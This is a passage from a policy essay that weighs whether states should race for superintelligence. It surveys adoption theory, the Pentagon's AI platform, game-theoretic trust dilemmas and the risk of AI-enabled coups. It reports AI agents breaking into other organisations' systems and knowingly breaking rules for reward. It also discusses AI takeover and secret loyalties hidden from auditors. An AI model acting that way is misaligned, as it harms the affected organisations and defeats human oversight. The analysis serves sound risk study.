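Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but he finds Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A country might have the best model while another has more factories, better drones or cheaper energy, and Amodei does not explain how the better model would overcome those advantages. Bauschard also asks why a technology powerful enough to outweigh them all should stay under American control. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that Amodei treats China as hostile and ignores the security dilemma. On this account, Americans who race because they expect hostility will take China's response as proof that they were right.

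Supporters can reply that their argument requires only a serious possibility that the rival is hostile. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival would use sole possession of superintelligence to conquer it, and that getting there first would remove this danger. Racing then makes sense as long as it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad outcome, such as losing control of the AI or provoking a war.

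The reply answers the charge of circularity, but it relies on two numbers that nobody knows. The rival can do the same calculation, and if both states race, neither can count on getting there first. Racing may also make the rival more hostile, which would change the 10 per cent figure. Supporters must still show that a lead can become military power before rivals catch up, and that the winner could control its own system and be trusted with it.

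Supporters of this view must also show that someone is bound to build powerful AI. If rivals could all agree to hold back, a state would not have to choose between winning and losing the race. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse. He notes that American and Soviet arms treaties in the 1980s left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. But a state that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months. The case for getting there first would be weaker if AI improved so slowly that cheating took years, or if other states could detect the work early, because they would then have time to respond.

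## The view that adoption matters more than exclusive access

A state that builds the best planning AI first still has to get its armed forces to use it. Some strategists think adoption decides who gains military power from AI, and that having the best model plays only a small part.

Suppose state A gets a planning AI six months before state B, but A's army needs 36 months to adopt it and B's needs only 24. B's staff will start using the AI 30 months after A got it, six months before A's staff do. A's six months of exclusive access would then have given it no advantage on the battlefield.

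The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, goes further, calling the American lead of months over Chinese models effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. But slow adoption cancels a lead only if the follower adopts faster. If country A gets a system six months before country B and each needs 36 months to adopt it, A's staff will still start using it six months before B's.

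Aaron Estes, a former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data, connects them to command systems and is willing to use them in real work.

### Money and organisational change

The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). According to the theory, who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it takes to adopt. Money is less of an obstacle when the technology also has a civilian market. Organisational change includes new kinds of unit, new career paths and new ideas about what the force is for. Horowitz expects armed forces to manage such change better if they invest in experiments, define their main task broadly and are young enough that few established groups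 can block reform.

Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a lot of reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had overtaken it in carrier warfare, partly because the Royal Air Force had controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the interwar period. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group must reorganise to recruit and train people for a single mission. Many newer groups adopted it, but older ones such as ETA, the Basque separatists, never did.

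A planning AI is probably more like the second example. An army can buy access to a commercial model for far less than a ship, but it may have to change who writes plans and who checks them. If Horowitz is right, the army that reorganises best will gain most, even if another country is richer or built the model.

In a 2018 passage that Ding and Dafoe quote in *Engines of Power* (2021), Horowitz wrote that military AI will probably spread quickly if armies use algorithms much like civilian ones. First-mover advantages, the extra gains from developing a technology before anyone else, would then be hard to keep. He allowed for exceptions if the most important uses come from purely military research, or if computing costs so much that only the wealthiest countries can afford the best systems.

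### General-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe also think adoption matters most, but they doubt that AI will narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. Such a technology keeps improving for decades, has many uses across industries, and reaches its full value only when people invent other things to go with it. Submarines are not a general-purpose technology because they have few uses outside war.

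According to Ding and Dafoe, a general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces through many separate, mostly unglamorous improvements. It also makes the whole economy more productive, so the country can build more weapons. Both effects take decades. Because civilian firms do most of the development, armed forces depend on them for engineers, suppliers and infrastructure. Ding and Dafoe therefore expect the advantage to go to armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them, while those without one can gain little even if they buy the technology.

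### How armies adopted electricity

Inventors produced practical dynamos in the early 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the sector's horsepower in 1899 and 55 per cent by 1919. Factories had run all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts, and replacing that engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

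Armed forces were also slow to adopt radio. The US Navy could have used it from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been used to making their own decisions at sea, and senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority. Aircraft carried radios by the end of the First World War, but these worked badly, and Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set until 1938.

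Few people guessed which military uses of electricity would matter. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected electric rays that could destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who promoted electrical equipment throughout his career, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Ding and Dafoe test their claim about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and in 1904 became the first to jam an enemy's radio in battle. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. In 1914, one of the two Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans could intercept detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Britain had a much stronger electrical industry, and during the war it jammed German signals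 and broke German codes.

Russia was also poorer than Britain, which could explain the difference without any theory about electricity. Ding and Dafoe answer that Russia nearly kept up in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad. This comparison is useful, but it covers only one other technology, and Russia still depended on Germany for the submarines' engines.

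Electricity had a large indirect effect on military power through manufacturing. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories, helped by cheap electricity, were making 30,000 a year. Similarly, an AI system that improved factories could do more for an army than one that improved its plans.

Ding and Dafoe think that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, counting from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They acknowledge evidence that economies now absorb such technologies faster. They also wrote before ChatGPT gave millions of people a general-purpose model they could use without new wiring.

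The history that supporters of this view cite also contains a counterexample. In 1917, British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, and its publication helped bring the Americans into the war. A small office did this long before most armed forces had finished electrifying. A planning AI that advised a single headquarters might likewise matter well before the rest of the army adopted it.

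### What a planning AI needs before it changes a decision

Even a single headquarters has to do a lot of preparation. The commander at the river needs usable data before her system can recommend a bridge, including how much weight each bridge can bear, where her lorries are and how much fuel they have. If separate databases give conflicting versions of these facts, the system will produce a plan that sounds certain but assumes a force different from the one she has.

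She also needs a secure network. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the Pentagon would add ChatGPT to its AI platform. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that staff could use it from 31 August, nearly seven months later, after months of security testing. ChatGPT is approved there only for unclassified work, and a plan to cross a defended river would be secret. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, explains in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) that secret work needs a cloud physically separate from other networks. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to buy AI supercomputers and modernise its computing infrastructure.

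At the front, the enemy may cut the connection to any cloud service. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which aims in part to develop AI that works when communications fail. The Cipher Brief describes it as still in early development.

Staff must know how to question the system and recognise a bad answer. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for the Pentagon's AI training, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*, reports that a special task force also places technical experts in operational units. Electricity created a similar shortage of trained people. Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the United States formed one in 1898, during its war with Spain. Ding and Dafoe think that a broad supply of ordinary AI engineers will matter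 more to armies than a few star researchers.

Testing for security is different from testing whether the advice is good. The staff could give the system the opening position of an old exercise and compare its plan with what the officers did, but they would need many such trials to learn when it fails. Estes says the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and trusted operational use.

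Finally, the commander must be willing to act on the advice, and her superiors must be willing to let her. The navy's fifteen-year delay with radio is the best historical estimate of how long this can take. A planning AI could cause the same quarrel as radio if it lets a distant headquarters second-guess officers in the field. Commanders may accept AI advice sooner on narrow questions. Michael says that people still draw up the Pentagon's target lists, while AI can suggest when to strike a target, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces.

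### How far the Pentagon has got

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI tools, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The platform reached over a million unique users in two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By April, staff had built 100,000 agents, or AI assistants for particular tasks (DefenseScoop, 2026).

The later figures are harder to interpret. On 12 June, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, compared with 80,000 AI users in December. He may have confused daily use with total use, because about two weeks later the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said that just over 1.6 million people had used the platform since it opened. In September a senior official gave a more informative figure of more than 2 million users in one week, according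 to Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) puts the heaviest users at about half a million, which is about one in seven of the department's people.

The Pentagon also made the platform mandatory, so some of these people may use it mainly because they were ordered to. Most of their work has little to do with fighting. Michael said in June that he was talking about "the average employee", not combat staff. His examples were job descriptions and an annual report to Congress that now takes five hours instead of 200. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that early users praised the platform for memos and slides, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier".

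On 31 August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, and a version of Elon Musk's Grok to its generative AI portal. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both may handle sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI's head of government business told Fortune (2026) that it would make unclassified work more efficient and free up time for the mission. The Pentagon is adopting AI on a large scale here, but as a tool for office work. We cannot tell from user numbers whether any commander has changed a plan because of it.

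### Evidence from China

There are no comparable user numbers for the Chinese military. The Cipher Brief reports that Beijing is rapidly deploying autonomous drone programmes, that its military doctrine now includes drone swarms, and that its system of government allows it to bring civilian AI companies directly into military modernisation. It also cites research by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found that the Chinese military was using the AI company DeepSeek to modernise its healthcare system. Ding and Dafoe expect mundane improvements of this kind to add up.

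This evidence shows little more than that China is trying to adopt AI. A government that can order companies to help the army can speed up purchasing, but it still has to clean up data and persuade officers to trust a machine. Ding and Dafoe cite Elsa Kania's finding that Chinese strategists look for "trump card" weapons to counter American strengths. If China puts most of its effort into that search, it could miss many of the smaller gains.

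### Five races instead of one

A single comparison of who is ahead in AI can therefore mislead. In July 2026 the research organisation RAND published a paper by Brian Jackson, who divides national competition into five races. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, credits the division to earlier work by Kahl and Mitre and by Predd. The races are:

1. to develop AGI;
2. to adopt AI throughout the economy;
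3. to dominate the global market for AI and the technology around it;
4. to adopt AI in the military and intelligence services;
5. to avoid a race to the bottom in safety that ends in a large disaster.

A country can lead in one race and trail in another. The United States has many of the best models but ranks 24th in the world for adoption, at 28 per cent, according to Stanford's AI Index, which The Cipher Brief cites. Singapore is at 61 per cent and the United Arab Emirates at 54. These are civilian figures, so they describe the second race and are only limited evidence about the fourth.

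Jackson adds that adopting AI also causes harms, such as accidents, misuse and unrest over lost jobs, which must be subtracted from a country's gains. He borrows Ding's image of a sprint to advanced AI followed by a marathon of adoption. A country that finishes second in the sprint can win the marathon if adoption harms it even slightly less.

Careful adoption becomes more valuable as AI does more damage. Suppose AI brings a country benefits worth 100 a year and costs of 80, so it gains 20. A rival starts three years later but manages the risks better, so its costs are 5 per cent lower, at 76, and it gains 24 a year. The rival's total gain overtakes the leader's 18 years after the leader started. If the leader's costs are 95 and the rival's are again 5 per cent lower, the rival overtakes after only about six years.

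### Whether AI could shorten adoption

Supporters of primacy can object that a long contest over adoption may never take place. If a superintelligence could disable rival forces by hacking, as Aschenbrenner suggests, the leading country would not have to wait for its own officers to learn a new way of planning.

Those who value exclusive access can also question whether adoption will be slow. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI systems that an organisation could employ like remote workers, which would read its files, use its ordinary software and learn the job. He thinks they may arrive before organisations have finished adopting earlier, clumsier models. Armies would then need less preparation for the new systems than for the older ones.

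If AI cut both armies' adoption times in the earlier example to a tenth, A would need 3.6 months and B 2.4. B's staff would start using the system 8.4 months after A first obtained it, so A's staff would have it to themselves for nearly five months. A short lead in models becomes more valuable when adoption is fast, even if the rival speeds up just as much.

There is some evidence that AI can speed up parts of the process. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is testing AI agents on its "authority to operate", the approval that software needs before it can run on the department's networks. Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, says that generative AI could do many of the compliance tasks that now require people to type out huge documents. The Department of War claims that users have cut many tasks from months to days. Like Michael's example of the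 report to Congress, this is an official's account of paperwork, and the department has an interest in the platform's success.

Faster paperwork shortens only part of adoption. Suppose that 12 of A's 36 months go on approvals and software, and the other 24 on exercises in which officers learn when to trust the system. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, adoption still takes about 25 months. To shorten the rest, officers would have to come to trust the AI sooner, or the AI would have to take over enough of their work that fewer of them had to learn to use it.

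## The view that seeking a monopoly endangers the state that seeks it

Other critics of the race, unlike those who stress adoption, accept that exclusive access to a powerful AI might be decisive, but they conclude that a state should not seek it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants supporters of primacy the premises that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to whichever state built it first, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

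They derive three dangers from these premises: rivals may attack the project, its builders may lose control of the system, and the few people who command it may take power at home. A state would have to avoid all three to gain anything worthwhile.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it met two conditions. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own projects, or interfere once they saw where the leader was heading. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman examine what follows if it meets both conditions, but do not claim that it will meet either.

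### Why a rival might attack

If one state could soon disarm all the others, its nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to stop it while they still could. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would not escalate. In a war game they cite about a race to powerful AI, states that had fallen behind regularly went to war.

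They see three ways the leader might avoid an attack, none of which helps the case for racing. If rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do, they are not racing, and the leader has no need to hurry. If the leader tries to hide its project, its electricity use, buildings and researchers will probably reveal it. If rivals hold off because they still expect to win, the race must be very close. On this argument, a lead as large as the two years that Aschenbrenner wanted would provoke an attack.

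Better security does not solve the problem. It may stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the model, but they would then have more reason to use force, and a project confined to a few guarded sites is easier to destroy.

This derivation has a weak point. A rival needs warning to attack in time, but superintelligence is supposed to be decisive only if the leap comes too suddenly for rivals to respond. The argument can still hold if a rival sees a large project years ahead and attacks on suspicion. But that rival would be risking nuclear war over a system that might never work, and a state that cares most about survival might well decline to attack.

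Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack, partly because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They describe other ways a race could lead to war. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so each side may believe that it would win. One side may enter a crisis without knowing that the other has hacked its systems. A state that fears for its nuclear forces may be quicker to use them, or may let an AI decide whether to launch them, even if its fears are unfounded. These dangers do not depend on how suddenly a decisive advantage could arrive, because they require only that states fear one.

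### Losing control of the system

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that the premises of the race make such a loss both worse and more likely. It would be worse because, almost by definition, a system that can defeat the armies of great powers can also defeat the army of the state that built it.

The claim about likelihood is weaker. A decisive advantage requires very fast improvement, and methods that control one generation of AI may fail on a far more capable one that arrives soon afterwards. A race also draws people and computing power away from safety work. But nobody knows how much time that work would need, and AI could speed it up too.

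Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing development would slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers who would have had a year to study each generation of AI have only six months before a stronger one replaces it, so they know less when they reach each new level of risk. Much safety research also consists of testing for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if a developer that finds one is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were also two of the three people who wrote about the triple risk a year later, so the two papers are not independent support for each other.

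Controlling the AI would not make victory safe either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes:

1. an AI with goals of its own takes over;
2. the people who control an obedient AI misuse it;
3. a state starts a war to prevent its rival from getting there first;
4. a series of smaller disruptions adds up to a collapse;
5. people gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back.

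A technical method for making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first of these dangers. Addressing the others would require laws, treaties and institutional changes, which need time and public debate, and a hurried, secret project allows little of either. The fourth and fifth are more speculative and could happen without a race, although haste would leave societies less time to adapt.

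In 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into other organisations' systems. Rendall and colleagues cite one of these incidents. The incidents show that current AI can knowingly break rules to get a reward, but not that a superintelligence would try to seize power or that its makers could not stop it.

Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety also depends on the government wanting to do so. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

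Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds the same exchange of safety for speed in domestic law and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments drop safety rules because they expect a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security, but Abiri argues that they get none of these. AI spreads so quickly that the lead lasts only months. Even if no one builds superintelligence, hostile states and criminals can then use similar systems for propaganda, hacking or biological weapons, and the country has fewer rules to protect it.

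Abiri's evidence for the claim about short leads is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. These figures appear to come from the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, so they don't show the size of the gap in late 2026. The claim that good rules can help innovation relies largely on studies of environmental regulation, which may not carry over to AI.

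Abiri's argument is also hard to reconcile with that of Katzke and Futerman. If leads disappear within months, the first state to build a powerful AI is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, and its rivals have less reason to attack. Critics of racing can argue that a monopoly is too dangerous to seek or that it would be too brief to be worth seeking, but each objection weakens the other.

### How a few people could take power at home

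The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap* is that the people who control a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their state would have over its rivals. A superintelligence's skills in planning, persuasion and hacking work against a court or an opposition party as well as against a foreign state. Military superiority alone does not give leaders this power at home. For example, a nuclear arsenal can destroy a foreign army but is little use for arresting a legislature. The argument depends on whether only a few people would control the system.

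Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how a single project could come to dominate AI development. The number of leading projects may shrink as costs rise, and the report cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The first project to automate AI research could pull ahead, then protect its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them. A government could also merge the companies into one national project to keep secrets from foreign rivals. Some supporters of primacy propose such a merger, which would remove competition between projects, one of the main domestic checks against a coup.

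Access may also narrow to a few people inside the leading project. A chief executive or senior official could escape the restrictions on ordinary employees and use more computing power for private purposes. Outsiders might not know how capable the project's system is. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally.

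Suppose a head of state has such a system and the opposition has only a weaker public model. The system could work out which voters to win over, which allies to recruit and in what order to weaken the institutions that limit the leader's power, so that each step had a respectable explanation. It could also tailor messages to different voters, spread disinformation and test which rumours most damaged an opponent.

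It could also search every statute and emergency power for a route that looked lawful. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws against every prominent critic and leave supporters alone. An opposition with an equally good system could look for the same loopholes and try to close them, or warn voters about the next step.

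Propaganda can matter during a coup as well as before it. Coups often succeed because people who might resist believe the plotters have already won. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support in the armed forces.

Forethought distinguishes exclusive access from two other dangers, singular loyalty and secret loyalty. An AI workforce has a singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader, as when military robots put a president's orders above the law. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, such as the executive whose company trained it. Both are most dangerous once armies and ministries have installed the systems. Exclusive access can be dangerous before then, because people plotting to seize power need only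 use the AI themselves.

Exclusive access to powerful AI could also help leaders make other AI systems loyal to them, either openly or secretly. A president could ask the system how to persuade the army to accept robots that obey only him. A chief executive could use it to hide an AI's loyalty to him from auditors, whose weaker AI would fail to find it.

### Preventing a domestic monopoly

Forethought's most direct remedy is shared access. Ideally, the public would have the same general AI help with strategy and other intellectual work as leaders have. If that were too risky, Forethought would give access to many employees, outside auditors and both the executive and legislative branches. More powerful hacking tools would stay under close supervision while trusted users repaired critical systems, and weapons research would need substantial government oversight.

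The armed forces should also buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could not spread through all their systems. Rules of use would require AI to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. Government AI should not serve a party's interests, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Auditors would check a model's training data and internal workings, as well as its answers, for hidden loyalties. Security measures would have to apply to senior executives too.

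Usage rules are hard to apply to political planning. A request for help with a coup can look much like a request for help with lobbying, and the purpose may become clear only over many sessions. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep records of how people use their systems and review those records later. A powerful leader could abolish some of these protections, but a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. Many people who might seize power would try only if they had an easy opportunity, so even imperfect protections could prevent some attempts.

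Sharing access to a system gives foreign spies more chances to steal it or copy its abilities, a drawback that supporters of primacy will notice at once. A government would have to decide how much risk from foreign spies to accept in return for protection against its own officials.

Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 made this a practical debate. The argument for the restriction was that companies running important software could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, which would make it harder for a small group to disrupt a country during a coup. Other developers would also probably catch up soon, so the exclusive access would be brief. The argument against the restriction was that a private company was deciding, without publicly agreed criteria, who could use a powerful tool and prepare a defence. A group that wanted to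 seize power would have a strong reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

Both arguments can be right, because the restriction protects against outsiders while giving more power to insiders. So far the restriction probably matters less for planning than for hacking, because ordinary customers can use much the same AI for planning as vetted ones.

People who doubt the danger can reply that a plotter needs soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or alert others, and that courts can rule a decree unlawful. Forethought agrees that the need for other people's cooperation has been a crucial check throughout history, but expects that check to weaken as AI replaces those people. Until then, someone with an exclusive planning AI has better advice but must still persuade people to act on it. The report covers courts only briefly. Courts depend on officials to carry out their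 rulings, so they would lose much of their power if obedient machines replaced those officials.

Rival domestic projects are another check. The Pentagon's AI platform already offers models from three companies. Forethought considers a single dominant project much more dangerous than several, but it still sees a serious risk when several companies are equally capable. Competition helps least if one system is clearly the best, because most officers will then choose the same adviser, as they do in the scenario above.

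### A trust dilemma

If winning the race is this dangerous, a state may prefer to hold back as long as its rival does the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game with two equilibria described earlier. Neither state wants to cheat unless it expects the other to, so an agreement may only need to let each see what the other is doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement would have to punish cheating severely enough to make racing unattractive.

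These are the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, with A's result first and B's second:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper's table produces this game only if one reads the column player's result first. In the usual order, with the row player's result first, holding back would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no dilemma.

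If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

In one of their own examples, restraint requires much more trust. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. It also believes that China is 20 per cent likely to build one if the United States does not, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its survival will build, because building carries the lower risk. Restraint would be the better choice only if the United States were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back.

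The example leaves out war and a takeover at home. If these added more than 10 percentage points to the risk from building, and the United States considered them equally bad, it would do better to hold back even with a 20 per cent chance that China would go ahead. The premises of the race therefore do not determine which game the states are playing, because that depends on the size of the three dangers, which nobody has measured.

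Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. The table gives one state's payoff for each outcome. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The prize is less certain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
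| Cooperation brings gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Making a race more dangerous is not enough to remove the incentive to race. In the second row, both states would be worse off if they both raced, but each would still rather race than hold back. The incentive to race while the other state holds back disappears only in the third row, where the prize is less certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a leader might have to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and that those rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres first.

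In the last row, holding back together becomes the best outcome, because cooperating states could share safety research, agree on tests and lower the risk of war. This assumes that the cooperation would work. Elsewhere in the table, the payoff for racing alone may still be too high, because a state that races alone can also lose control of its AI.

To trust each other, states would need some way to check for cheating. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating can also reveal military secrets. This would be a serious obstacle to a treaty on AI in general, because armies and civilian companies use the same systems. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would depend on it yet. They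 concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites.

### Whether restraint hands over the lead

Supporters of primacy object that if a careful state holds back, a less scrupulous one will take the lead. The payoffs above support part of this objection, because a state that holds back alone always gets 0, the worst result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They argue that no state is in that position, because a state's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

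They also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun, because governments were spending relatively little on frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and companies published many advanced models as open-weight. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China.

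This evidence covers only China's public statements and actions, so it cannot rule out a secret programme or a later change of policy. It is also not very reassuring if American statements can start a race, because a cautious Chinese government would have to plan for the possibility that the White House meant its promise of a decisive and enduring advantage.

A state has choices other than racing and stopping. It could try to deter its rivals by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. This arrangement is known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether it would make war less likely. The state could also share its safety research. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Even a ruthless government would have reason to use shared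 safety research, because it wants to keep control of its own AI. Sharing would make a rival less likely to lose control of a superintelligence, but it would not stop the rival from using one to dominate others.

Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage. A government could try to stay ahead in chips, military software and adoption while refusing to build a superintelligence, but this requires a recognisable line between the two. If companies approach superintelligence by making each commercial model a little better at AI research, there may be no separate project to give up, and a government that wanted only to keep its general lead could join the race without intending to.

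## How much current AI improves military and political planning

The three views disagree mostly about systems that nobody has built. Today's systems are easier to judge because people can test them. A government deciding whether to rush to get powerful AI, or whom to deny access to it, should want to know how much today's systems improve military and political plans.

### A test that would measure the advantage

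The most direct test would be to play the same exercise many times under four conditions, with a planning AI on neither side, only on side A, only on side B, and on both. If A won 50 per cent of the games without AI and 65 per cent when only A had it, exclusive access would have raised A's win rate by 15 percentage points. The games in which both sides had the system would show how much of that gain A loses when its rival also has it. People should play both sides, with the AI only advising them, since armies say they intend to use it this way.

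The main obstacle is the number of games needed. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 40 games per condition to detect a rise in A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, and nearly 400 to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. Armies can't run that many games with human players. *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an Air Force wargame in March 2026 occupied more than 150 people for two weeks.

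League and Dawson (2026) complain in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most of the supposedly scientific wargames they reviewed had too few control games for comparison. Using AI players could make many more games affordable, but someone would first have to show that the AI players behave enough like human ones.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Park, Shim and Kim, whose affiliations include South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency, write in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) that military security and commercial interests keep most evaluations of complete planning systems from the public. An army may therefore have run the four-way test in secret. The experiments below each cover only part of that test, so they are indirect evidence about the value of exclusive access.

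### The Air Force's trials of AI-written plans

In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force said that in the first trial, AI made planning about seven times faster without adding mistakes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

The second trial, in July, came closest to comparing a side that has AI with one that does not. Six teams from industry and one from the military had two weeks to build software that chooses the best available weapon for a given target. The final demonstrations compared crews using software with crews working alone, though the crews did not fight each other.

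According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), AI tools tested by the Air Force made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people alone, and were about as accurate as people.

A general on the programme gave reporters a less favourable account. People wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if the human plans contained about as many errors as the AI's.

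Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, roughly 300 per problem. In one case, only 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid. At that rate, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours. In practice she would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of options.

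In the third trial, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan whole courses of action for problems such as carrying out an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. According to the Air Force's Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its options met that standard.

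The gap is striking, but the conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trials, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and statistics beforehand, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure, while the best tools kept every detail. That advantage matters in war, where staffs also face unfamiliar problems. The gap would probably have been smaller on problems that the officers knew well.

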